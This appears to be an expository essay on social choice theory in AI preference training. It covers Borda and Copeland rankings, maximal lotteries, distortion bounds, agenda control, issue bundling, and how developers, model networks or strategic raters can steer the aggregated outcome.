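The Borda ranking determines which responses gain most relative to their starting probabilities, but an initially rare response may still be rare after training. Suppose the starting model gives x, y and z with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the developer draws the alternatives from the same distribution. Then z has the highest score, but the trained model still gives x more often than z unless β is above about 6.

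### Keeping only the majority's choice

Halpern and colleagues say that when several annotators judge the same pair, many developers record only the majority's choice. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 or 0. If the alternatives are drawn uniformly, y's Borda score depends only on how many other responses y beats, and ranking responses by this number is the Copeland rule.

With majority labels, a Condorcet winner comes first under any sampling distribution that includes every response. If the winner makes up a share w of the alternatives, its Borda score is 1 − w/2, because it beats every other response and ties with itself. Any other response loses to the winner, so its Borda score is below 1 − w. The favourable result in Xiao and colleagues is based on this. However, the size of the winner's lead in the fitted scores is arbitrary, because raising the score of a response that never loses always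 improves the fit. The developer therefore has to limit the scores by some other means.

Majority labels don't resolve a cycle. In the example, each of the three responses beats one other and loses to one, so all three get the same score under uniform sampling. Training then leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the starting model. With unequal sampling, the order again depends on which alternatives are sampled more often. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, so a 51 per cent majority counts the same as a 99 per cent one.

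Xiao and colleagues also use their result to explain why standard training works well in practice, where usually only one annotator judges each pair. This explanation is less convincing, because the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels may not be the public's. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer one response to each of nine others, and a different random person judges each pair. The chance that all nine labels favour that response is 0.6⁹, or about 1 per cent. A reward model trained on many prompts also can't fit every label separately. It has to give similar scores to similar responses, so individual labels tend to average out into proportions, which again produces the Borda ranking.

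### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Another approach is to train the model to mix its responses instead of ranking them. For two responses, let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every response z,

Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0

On average, people like a response drawn from p at least as much as any fixed alternative, and therefore any other mix. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that a maximal lottery always exists and that linear programming can find one efficiently. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it probability 1.

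In the example, the margins are 0.3 for x over y, 0.5 for y over z, and 0.2 for z over x. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which here is 0.5 for x, 0.2 for y and 0.3 for z. Its average margin against x, for instance, is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0. The result doesn't depend on how often each response appears among the alternatives, as long as the data give accurate margins for every pair.

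Nash Learning from Human Feedback applies the same idea by training a model to give responses that are preferred at least half the time over those of any rival model. For a single prompt, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, its solution is a maximal lottery.

Liu and colleagues proved that Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only in a limited sense. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response to every alternative, the model always gives that response, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer. Even in a cycle, the probability of a response doesn't match the share of people who rank it first. In the example, 35 per cent of people rank y first, but the model gives y only 20 per cent of the time.

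The lottery can also give a response a higher probability after some people move it down their rankings. Suppose a quarter of the people who rank the responses x, y, z change their minds and put y first, so that x's majority over y shrinks from 65 to 55 per cent. The probability of x then rises from 0.5 to 0.625. This happens because z loses only to y, so z's probability falls when x beats y by less, and x's probability rises. As x's margin over y approaches zero, the probability of x approaches 0.71. Once y beats x, y is the Condorcet winner and the probability of x drops to zero. With the penalty for leaving the starting model, this drop is steep but continuous.

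A maximal lottery restores a form of majority stability, since no other mix of responses beats it on average. But a user still receives one response at a time, and in a cycle a majority would prefer some other response.

### How much welfare comparisons can miss

None of these methods takes account of how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 per cent of people value one response at 0.5 and a second at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40 per cent value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The second response has the higher average value, 0.64 against 0.30, but the first wins 60 per cent of the votes, so both Bradley–Terry fitting and Nash learning favour it. If the smaller group valued the responses at 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the votes would be the same, but the first response would have the higher average.

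Distortion measures the worst loss of this kind. It is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the least favourable case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved for people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that someone prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here u is the person's value for a response, between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. For large η:

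| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fitting, with no penalty for leaving the starting model | Between about η and a multiple of η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that sees one comparison from each person | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee, and Halpern and colleagues report that this remains true with the penalty, if we compare it only with models that depart no further from the starting model. But when η is 50, the guarantee ensures only about one twenty-fifth of the best achievable average value. The guarantee weakens as η grows because the more reliably people choose the response they value more, the less their choices show how much more they value it. When η is 50, someone who values one response just 0.1 more than another chooses it 99 per cent of the time, almost as often as someone who values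 it much more.

The bounds describe worst cases and don't show that Nash learning does better on typical prompts. A more promising way to reduce the loss is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how the different types of preference are distributed in the population. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

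### When the score has to be a formula

The Borda result assumes that every response has its own free score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so that it can also score new responses. In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum

r(y) = θ · φ(y)

where φ(y) lists the features of response y and θ lists their weights. If each annotator also judges responses this way, each person is a direction in feature space, as in directional voting. People's average utility is then also a weighted sum, so a linear reward model could represent it exactly. But fitting the model to comparisons doesn't generally find those weights, and it can even reverse a preference that everyone shares.

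In the following example, people weigh two features, detail and politeness. Everyone gives politeness a small positive weight of 0.1, but 60 per cent of people want more detail (weight 1) and 40 per cent want less (weight −1).

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0.23 |
| S | 10 | 1 | 0.48 |

The larger group ranks the responses S, R, P, Q and the smaller group ranks them P, Q, R, S. Everyone prefers P to Q, which differs only in being slightly less polite, but the fitted model scores Q higher. R and S both beat Q by 60 to 40, but S has ten times as much detail as R, so a positive weight on detail alone would put S much too far ahead. Since R is less polite than S, a negative weight on politeness brings their scores closer together and improves the overall fit. That weight also puts Q above P, but the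 two are so similar that this error barely worsens the fit.

Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this kind of failure is possible for a broad class of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, summarise later results on two requirements. Unanimity means that a response everyone prefers to another gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency means that if there are no cycles, the scores follow the majority's choice on every pair. Loss-based fitting of a linear reward model can violate both, as can fitting a polynomial of limited degree. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, unanimity holds, but majority consistency can still fail. Majority labels don't solve the problem, because no rule that uses only the majority relation can guarantee unanimity with linear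 scores.

Ge and colleagues found a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order and skips any response that a linear score could not place there without violating unanimity. However, it assumes that each person's ranking follows from some linear score, which may not be true with real features. If three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear score can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it can't represent someone who likes the middle one best.

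Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by allowing a separate correction to each response's score, and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements. The size of this correction measures how far people's preferences are from anything the features can express. But a response that nobody has judged has no correction, so the deployed model must score it with the linear part alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this version reduced violations of the two requirements by 16 per cent compared with ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fitting.

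Their method also has to handle cycles, since no scores can satisfy every majority preference in a cycle. It drops enough majority preferences to break every cycle but keeps all unanimous ones, and it still ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. In the example with x, y and z, dropping any one of the three majority preferences breaks the cycle. Dropping z over x puts x first, dropping x over y puts y first, and dropping y over z puts z first.

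## Agenda control: how the choice and order of proposals decide the outcome

Agenda control is the influence someone gains over a collective decision by choosing which options people compare, in what order, and when the comparisons stop. In a three-way cycle, leaving out one comparison settles which option comes first, so whoever chooses the comparisons can choose the winner. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) defines agenda control for a single setter, who picks the options and their order but can't leave out the status quo. The setter may have no vote, and every change still needs a majority.

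Agenda control can be enough to defeat the majority even without a cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied a setter who makes a single proposal. If voters reject it, they get a fallback that the setter doesn't control, such as last year's budget. On the caution axis alone, groups A, C and B want 0, 3 and 6. If the model is at 6 and the setter wants 0, the setter can propose 0.1. A votes for it, and so does C, because 0.1 is slightly closer to 3 than 6 is. A majority would have preferred 3 to either option, but the setter doesn't propose it. If the model starts at 3, the setter can't move it.

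On a single dimension, each successful proposal narrows the range of proposals the agenda setter can pass next, but with two dimensions a series of votes can widen that range.

### A path that every group regrets

Suppose the model is at (3,2) and the setter wants it at (6.6, −6.7), which is more cautious than even B wants and far less frank than anyone wants. McKelvey's theorem implies that some series of majority votes leads there, and in this case three votes are enough. The table gives each group's distance from the model.

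| Behaviour | A | B | C | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 4.00 | Starting point |
| (0, 3.5) | 3.50 | 6.95 | 3.91 | A and C |
| (6.6, 6.8) | 9.48 | 6.83 | 3.69 | B and C |
| (6.6, −6.7) | 9.40 | 6.73 | 13.20 | A and B |

Each change wins by two groups to one, yet all three groups end up farther from the model than they started. Every proposal gives two groups a small gain and the third a large loss, and each group takes the large loss once. In the first vote, A and C each gain about 0.1 while B loses 3.3.

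The voters would unanimously undo all of this in a fourth vote between (6.6, −6.7) and (3, 2), so the setter must be able to end the voting as well as choose the proposals.

The setter also has to know what every group wants, and on the path above, the groups have to support changes that barely help them. If they ignored gains of less than 0.1, the first vote would fail, because C gains only 0.095. But the groups are so divided that the setter could choose a slightly different path, through (0.5, 3.2) and (6.4, 6.15) to (6.3, −5.8). Each change on that path brings its supporters at least 0.2 closer to what they want, and all three groups still end up worse off.

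### When voters look ahead

Now suppose the setter has to announce all three original proposals before the first vote. C prefers (6.6, 6.8) to (0, 3.5), but sees that A and B would then move the model to (6.6, −6.7). C therefore joins A in voting against (6.6, 6.8). A and C also prefer (0, 3.5) to (6.6, −6.7), so the model stays at (0, 3.5).

In the 1984 published version of *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Shepsle and Weingast showed that when everyone acts strategically, a setter who fixes the agenda in advance can't obtain any option that the status quo covers. A covered option loses to the status quo and to everything that beats the status quo. The point (3, 2) covers (6.6, −6.7), so no fixed agenda starting at (3, 2) leads to (6.6, −6.7) if voters look ahead.

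The setter can still obtain some options that lose to the status quo. Most of the public prefers (3, 2) to (6.6, 6.8), but the setter can propose (6.6, 6.8) first and (0, 3.5) second. If the first proposal passes, it then beats (0, 3.5) with the votes of B and C. If it fails, (0, 3.5) beats (3, 2) with the votes of A and C. The first vote is therefore a choice between (6.6, 6.8) and (0, 3.5). (6.6, 6.8) is almost twice as far from B's ideal point as the present model is, but B votes for it because (0, 3.5) is slightly worse.

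How much the setter can still decide depends on the yolk's radius, r. Feld and colleagues note that when the agenda is fixed and voters look ahead, the outcome can be at most 4r farther from the yolk's centre than the status quo is. That limit is 7.4 units for the three groups, but only about 0.2 for the five groups whose preferences are nearly balanced. The limit falls to 2r if the status quo has to enter the voting last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires, because the outcome must then beat it directly. A setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the status quo in at most two votes, whether or not voters look ahead.

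Strategic voting can restrict outcomes even more than these limits suggest. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, derived the exact conditions for an option to win under an amendment procedure and showed that the uncovered set can include options that don't meet them.

### Proposals that respond to each vote

A setter who doesn't have to announce the agenda can choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analysed this case in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, voting lasts for a known number of rounds. In each round the setter makes a proposal, and the winner of the vote becomes the default for the next round. Voters correctly anticipate what will follow. The setter gains flexibility but can't commit to later proposals, so it isn't obvious whether this is better for the setter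 than a fixed agenda.

Their example has four options, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z. Three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

Majorities prefer w to x, x to y, and y to z. Majorities also prefer z to x and y to w, and all three voters prefer z to w. The default is z, the setter's last choice. We can find the result by working backwards from the last round. The table shows the final outcome for each default and number of rounds left.

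| Rounds left | Default z | Default y | Default x | Default w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | x | w | w |
| 2 | x | w | w | w |
| 3 | w | w | w | w |

With one round left, the setter proposes their favorite among the options that can beat the default. With two rounds left and z as the default, the setter proposes y. Voters know that the final outcome will be x if they accept y and y if they reject it. Most prefer x to y, so the proposal passes. With three rounds left and z still the default, accepting y leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve y, then x, then w.

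The setter ends up with w, although every voter would rather have stayed at z. Voter 1 even begins by voting for y, their last choice. The same two voters approve every change here, whereas McKelvey's path needs a different majority at each step. With a fixed agenda, the setter could have gotten only x.

Ali and colleagues call a collective choice manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. They proved that when the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, manipulability is necessary and sufficient for the setter to get the favourite from every starting point, given enough rounds. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough. This holds whether an accepted proposal ends the session or becomes the next default. In continuous policy spaces, the setter gets arbitrarily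 close to the favourite, provided each voter always breaks the same tie the same way.

If the condition fails, the setter can get stuck at an option because no majority will vote for anything the setter likes better. A fixed agenda may then work better for the setter, who can use it to commit to a later proposal as a threat. Without that commitment, voters wouldn't believe the threat, because they know the setter would propose something else when the time came.

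### Why a third issue gives the setter more power

With two axes and the three groups, whether the condition holds depends on where the setter's ideal point is. A setter whose ideal point is inside the triangle can always find two groups who will accept a move closer to that point. But if the setter wants (3, −4) and the model is at (3, 0), no change is possible. A wants less caution and B wants more, so they can't agree on a change, and C wants more frankness while the setter wants less.

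Ali and colleagues proved that with three or more axes and Euclidean preferences, the condition holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points. In three dimensions, it holds whenever no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane. From any point, a small step at right angles to the setter's preferred direction leaves the setter only very slightly worse off. In three dimensions these sideways steps form a plane, and within it the voters' preferences almost never have the exact balance that Plott's condition requires, so a majority supports some sideways step. The setter can then tilt that step slightly towards their own ideal point, gaining more from the tilt than they lose from the sideways movement.

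A setter can gain by reopening an issue that is already settled in the setter's favour. Suppose the third axis is wordiness, all three groups want it to be 0, and the setter wants (3, −4, 1). The model is at (3, 0, 1), so its wordiness already suits the setter. The setter can propose (3, −0.3, 0.8), which reduces both wordiness and frankness. This moves the model slightly closer to what A and B want, from a distance of 3.16 to 3.12, and closer to what the setter wants, from 4 to 3.7. The setter can later win back the wordiness by giving up a little on frankness. Improvements like these exist from every point except the setter's ideal, so with enough rounds the model ends up arbitrarily close to (3, −4, 1), which all three groups like less than the starting point.

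This result holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants an outcome far from all of their ideal points. But the setter may then need a very large number of rounds, because each round can move the final outcome at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre.

Side payments remove much of this protection. Suppose the setter can take benefits from anyone and redistribute them to everyone else, and a proposal needs q of n votes. Then the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to get their preferred outcome. This is three rounds for a simple or two-thirds majority, and ten if a proposal needs 90 per cent of the votes. In each round, the setter can take benefits from people whose votes aren't needed and give a little of them to the others to win their votes. The setter ends up paying nobody, because the possibility of payments is enough. The result doesn't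 cover rules that give some voter a veto.

### Deadlines and agreements between voters

The setter's power depends on voters knowing which round is the last. In the four-option example, suppose voting can go on indefinitely and the default is y. A majority prefers x to y, but voters know that if they accept x, the setter will then propose w, which beats x. Since a majority prefers y to w, they reject x and keep y. If the default is z instead, they accept y and stay there. A deadline helps the setter because voters know that no later proposal can replace the final one.

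Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) analysed this kind of open-ended bargaining in general. Ali and colleagues conclude from those two papers that a setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single proposal, and sometimes does worse. They suggest that a setter without a natural deadline has a reason to invent one, for example by creating a crisis. Ali and colleagues' own result still applies when the deadline is uncertain at first, if the players learn it enough rounds in advance.

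The theorem also assumes that voters don't make binding agreements. The three voters in the example could all gain by agreeing to reject every proposal and keep z. But if z were still the default in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would do better by breaking the agreement and accepting y, so a promise alone would not be enough. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs could limit the setter's power. This seems the most important gap, since that power comes from playing voters off against one another.

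### Evidence from committees and legislatures

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) tested their theory of agenda influence on a real vote that was about to take place in a large flying club they belonged to, over the size and composition of its fleet. They also ran experiments, which indicated that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

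Plott and Levine's theory covers votes between sets of options. A voter might choose the set with their favourite option, or avoid the set with their least favourite. The two therefore treated each voter as following one of several decision rules at random.

The earlier example with behaviours X, Y and Z shows how much the division into sets can matter. Group A ranks them X, Y, Z; group B ranks them Z, X, Y; and group C ranks them Y, Z, X. If each group chooses the set that contains its favourite, the setter can get any of the three:

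| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y, against Z | X against Y | X |
| Y or Z, against X | Y against Z | Y |
| X or Z, against Y | X against Z | Z |

But if each group avoids the set that contains its least favourite, Z wins the first of these agendas outright. The setter therefore needs to know how people decide as well as what they want. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone is enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but they didn't know how wide the range of those circumstances was.

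In another experiment from 1978, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott studied committees in which one member's decisions took effect only if a majority ratified them. The core of a cooperative game representing this procedure predicted the outcomes much better than rival theories. This lends some support to Ali and colleagues' model, because the options that their setter can't improve on also form the core of a game in which every winning coalition includes the setter. However, some participants seem to have regarded the core outcome as fair, so the setter's power may not fully explain the results.

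Evidence from legislatures also supports the general claim that setting the agenda gives people power. Ali and colleagues cite findings by Berry and Fowler that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Fouirnaies that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. These findings are much weaker evidence that a setter can become a dictator, because that requires voters to reason correctly through several rounds and still fail to cooperate.

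### Bundles that defeat the majority issue by issue

A setter can also control the outcome by bundling issues, without any cycle or carefully ordered series of votes. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) studies a setter who groups yes-or-no issues into bundles, each of which voters must accept or reject as a whole. In the model, everyone gives every issue the same weight, and nobody's view on one issue depends on the result of another.

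For example, suppose five people vote on three changes. One person wants all three, one wants the first and second, one wants the first and third, one wants only the first, and one wants none. If the changes are bundled into a single vote, they pass three to two, because three people like more of them than they dislike. In separate votes, the second and third changes would each lose three to two.

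Even a unanimous vote on a bundle of changes is weak evidence of what voters want on each issue. In one of the paper's examples, all seven voters reject a bundle of nine changes, although seven of the changes have majority support. Support is spread so evenly that each voter favors only four changes and opposes five, so no voter likes the bundle as a whole. Jones and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, in which a party draws electoral districts to waste its opponents' votes.

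Splitting a bundle doesn't necessarily help. In another example, with 13 voters and 21 issues, one bundle contains the 11 issues with majority support and a second contains the other 10. The first bundle fails and the second passes, so the group gets the opposite of what the majority wants on every issue.

To see whether this could happen with real opinions, Jones and colleagues created 1,000 imaginary committees from responses to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. Each committee had 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. For each one, they tried every way of dividing 11 political issues into bundles, each with an odd number of issues. In every committee, some division made the majority lose on more than half of the issues. The worst division usually made it lose on seven or eight, and in one committee on ten.

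These figures describe the most damaging bundles a setter could find, not typical ones. Random bundles gave slightly positive results on average, and dividing them further at random improved the results. The survey sample also favoured the setter in some ways. The researchers removed the four issues with the most agreement and everyone who was neutral on any of the remaining 11, which left only about a tenth of the respondents. The model can't represent people with no opinion on some issues, who might have been harder or easier to manipulate.

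The search also requires knowing each committee member's view on every issue. Jones and colleagues point out that real setters often have at least part of this information. The chair of a congressional committee probably knows a good deal about what its members want, and companies spend heavily to learn what their customers prefer.

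## Who steers a model trained on many people's preferences

An AI developer has more control than a committee chair, who may control the agenda but usually has to accept the committee's members and voting rule. The developer chooses whose preferences to collect and how to combine them, writes the questions, picks the prompts and outputs that people compare, selects the model that training starts from, and decides when training stops. Any of these choices can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

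### Where the comparison with an agenda setter fails

In a standard training run, each rater judges isolated pairs of responses, and the developer fits one reward model to all the judgments at once. Voters in the agenda models instead choose between a proposal and a standing default. A single fit therefore can't produce a long path of majority votes or let a setter manipulate the outcome by adapting each proposal to the last vote.

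Standard reward fitting also doesn't use pairwise majority votes, and its Borda-like scores give people a protection that those votes lack. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score however the developer samples the alternatives. The three-vote path from (3, 2) to (6.6, −6.7) left all three groups worse off. A single fit that gave each of these behaviours its own score would rank (3, 2) higher.

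In other ways the developer has more freedom than a setter, who needs a majority for every change. In the earlier three-way cycle, changing how often each response appeared among the alternatives could make any of the three win. The developer can also leave out a response that most people would prefer, as Romer and Rosenthal's setter does.

The comparison with agenda control works better over several releases. If a developer replaces its model only when most users prefer the new version, each release is a majority vote between the current model and a challenger the developer picks. The results on agenda control then apply, provided that users notice small improvements and the developer knows what different groups want.

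### Questions, prompts and candidate outputs

Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) groups the ways of steering a collective choice by whether they affect who counts, how people's values are measured, or how the measurements are combined. A designer has to decide all three before there is any collective view to consult, so asking what society wants can't settle them. Several answers are usually defensible, and Baum warns that a designer can choose the one that favours the outcome they already prefer.

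Loaded questions can steer people, and so can neutral questions that leave out a trade-off. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a project that collected views on how the company's models should behave, people judged each difference in behaviour in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotic content without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

A preference can affect training only if some prompt brings it out, however many people share it. In 2023 Anthropic used public votes to write a constitution, a list of principles for a model's behaviour, and trained an experimental model on it. The method, Constitutional AI, has a model judge which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle. Anthropic reused the prompts it had used with its own constitution, which its paper *Collective Constitutional AI* calls "likely a mistake" because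 some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The best evidence about the effect of candidate responses concerns near-duplicates. Adding copies of a response has much the same effect on Borda scores as drawing that response more often. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) demonstrated this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original answers, standard reward fitting gave the highest average score to those about romance. When the researchers added near-copies of some answers, those about art scored highest. They note that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

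Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one illustration, three responses are at corners of a unit square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. After a near-copy is added at (0.9, 1), the two have a combined weight of 0.42. If every response counted equally, adding the copy would raise their share from a third to a half. In the Paris experiment, adding the near-copies barely changed the weighted scores.

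This limits the influence of whoever supplies the copies, but gives some influence to whoever defines the space. In the experiment, the researchers measured distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. Someone who wanted to promote an answer could still write versions whose embeddings are far apart but which make the same point. The guarantee also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice a response often appears in only one comparison.

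### Who the raters are and how much each one counts

If half the raters belong to group A and a quarter each to B and C, but the three groups are equally large in the population, the average of the raters' ideal points is (2.25, 1.5) instead of (3, 2). The model is therefore less cautious and less frank than the population prefers on average.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to correct such imbalances with sortition, the random selection under quotas used for citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 raters from PRISM, a dataset that links people's ratings of chatbot conversations to their demographic details. The panel's make-up was within 10 per cent of US population shares on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. They trained one set of models only on the panel's preferences and another on all the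 raters' preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of selection for the panel. In both cases they averaged each rater's comparisons first, so that people who had judged more pairs didn't count for more.

The models were compared against a 75-clause constitution from Anthropic's 2023 exercise. Under all six ranking methods, the models trained on the panel came first, and those trained on the weighted pool beat those trained on the unweighted pool. The effects grew with model size, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the choice of raters measurably changes a model's behaviour.

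It is weaker evidence for preferring a panel to weighting. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The panel's lead may therefore come from the particular panel they drew or from differences in how training went. Quotas also correct only for imbalances linked to the chosen attributes. If group A is over-represented among raters of every age, religion and level of education, matching the population on those attributes still leaves A with too much weight.

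### The rule, the starting model and the moment to stop

Even after the developer has fixed the raters and their answers, choices that nobody asks the raters about can decide the outcome. One is the aggregation rule. For the three groups, theoutcome depended on whether the rule took the mean or the median on each axis. Another is the starting model, also called the reference model, because a response that it rarely gives may stay rare unless β, the strength of training, is also set high.

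When a developer trains a model in rounds, using each round's result as the next round's reference model, the choice of when to stop can determine which response the model usually gives. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response y to y′, but the starting model gives y once for every hundred times it gives y′. With β at 10, each round multiplies the odds of y by about 58, so the model gives y 37 per cent of the time after one round and 97 per cent after two. If the developer stopped after the first round, the model would still usually give y′, although most people prefer y.

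### When models learn from one another

Developers can also train models on other models' outputs or judgments, so preferences can combine across a network of models. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) analyses models that each have their own preference data and observe some of the others. In the main case, each model repeatedly improves its score against a fixed outside standard, while training penalises it for moving away from an average of the models it observes.

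Each model divides its attention among the models it observes, including itself. A model's influence is the long-run share of time that a random walk spends at that model. The walk can start at any model, and each step goes to a model that the current one observes, with probabilities given by the current model's attention. Vojnović proves that if every model can be reached from every other and all of them keep updating, they converge on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. Each model's weight is its influence multiplied by its β.

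Equal numbers therefore don't guarantee equal weight. Suppose many models observe one central model, and each gives it twice as much attention as the central model gives all of them together. The central model then has two-thirds of the influence, whether it has ten followers or ten thousand. If its reward model is wrong because of bad data or deliberate manipulation, the error affects the whole network in proportion to that influence.

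In another example, a central model has a quarter of the influence and values response P at 6 and Q at 0. Two other models share the rest of the influence and value Q 1 point above P. With a fixed outside standard, P wins, because 0.25 × 6 is more than 0.75 × 1. If the models instead score responses by how often they beat the network's current outputs, even the strongest preference can count for no more than a certain win, which is 0.5 above an even chance. The central model adds at most 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, to P's side. The other two prefer Q 73 per cent of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance, so they add 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, to Q's side, and Q wins although no model's preferences have changed.

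A frozen model, one that never updates, has a different kind of power. If all the others observe it, directly or through one another, and the standard is fixed, they end up at its position, adjusted by their own rewards, wherever they started. Suppose the central model in the example is frozen, and the other two each give it 20 per cent of their attention and themselves the rest. Each follower then counts its own preference five times (1/0.2). The frozen model's 6-point preference for P outweighs this by 1 point, so the followers give P 71 per cent of the time and Q 26 per cent, although they prefer Q. If they gave the frozen model only 10 per cent of their attention, they would count their own preferences ten times and give Q about 97 per cent of the time. The frozen model therefore sets the position the others depart from, but whoever sets their attention decides how far they depart.

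Vojnović also ran a small experiment with three copies of a language model, each trained towards a different quality that people had rated. One copy had the largest weight, in one run because of its β and in another because of the attention it received. After 25 rounds, the group favoured the response with the highest weighted score on 94 and 93 per cent of the prompts where weighting made a difference. At the start it had favoured the other response on most of these prompts. The balance had changed by the fifth round, so stopping early could have reversed the result. The experiment tracked only the relative odds of two given responses, not what the models would have written freely. How well the theory describes the AI industry depends on how much developers train on one another's outputs, which the theory takes as given.

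### Steering by the participants

Raters can also steer a model by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier cycle among x, y and z, y narrowly comes first with uniform sampling. The largest group, 40 per cent of people, ranks the responses x, y, z. If a quarter of this group pretends to rank y last, the Borda score of y falls from 0.533 to 0.5, and their favourite, x, wins with 0.517. If the whole group does this, their least favourite, z, wins with 0.583. Steering this way therefore takes coordination and a good estimate of what everyone else will report.

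Exaggeration is easier when people state how much they want and the developer averages the answers. If group B wants a caution level of 6 but claims to want 15, the three groups' average rises from 3 to 6, while the median stays at 3.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that, with linear reward models, a single strategic labeller can make one existing method designed for labellers with diverse preferences perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, one labeller disagrees with all the others and gains great influence over the trained model by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

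A method is strategy-proof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Their proof translates the training problem into an election. A classic theorem on strategic voting implies that the method either always follows the same labeller or always chooses between the same two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

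They avoid this result by adding assumptions and accepting approximate strategy-proofness. Their method estimates each labeller's reward weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. The most a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each labeller.

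This is a real advance, but its conditions are demanding. The developer must be able to set the average level of each feature independently, which is impossible if, say, extra caution always makes answers less detailed. The performance guarantee also includes a term that grows with k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Keeping that term small requires n to be much larger than k², so 1,000 labellers would each need to make well over a million comparisons. The method may do better in practice than guaranteed, but the guarantee suits a small number of labellers or organisations that each supply a lot of data.

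Baum considers a wider range of tactics, from hacking the system and deceiving its designers to, in the extreme, killing people who hold other values. The tactic most relevant to AI is mass-producing voters. If AI systems counted as participants, someone could copy one many times and dominate the vote. A similar risk arises today if a developer collects opinions online and can't tell people from bots. Baum's definition of manipulation includes education and honest persuasion, so calling a tactic manipulation doesn't mean it is wrong.

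### Who decided in three real cases

Developers' own documents show how these choices have worked in practice. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes more fully the exercise Anthropic ran in 2023 with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI's 2025 project aimed to improve its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, written mainly by its own staff, for its general-access Claude models.

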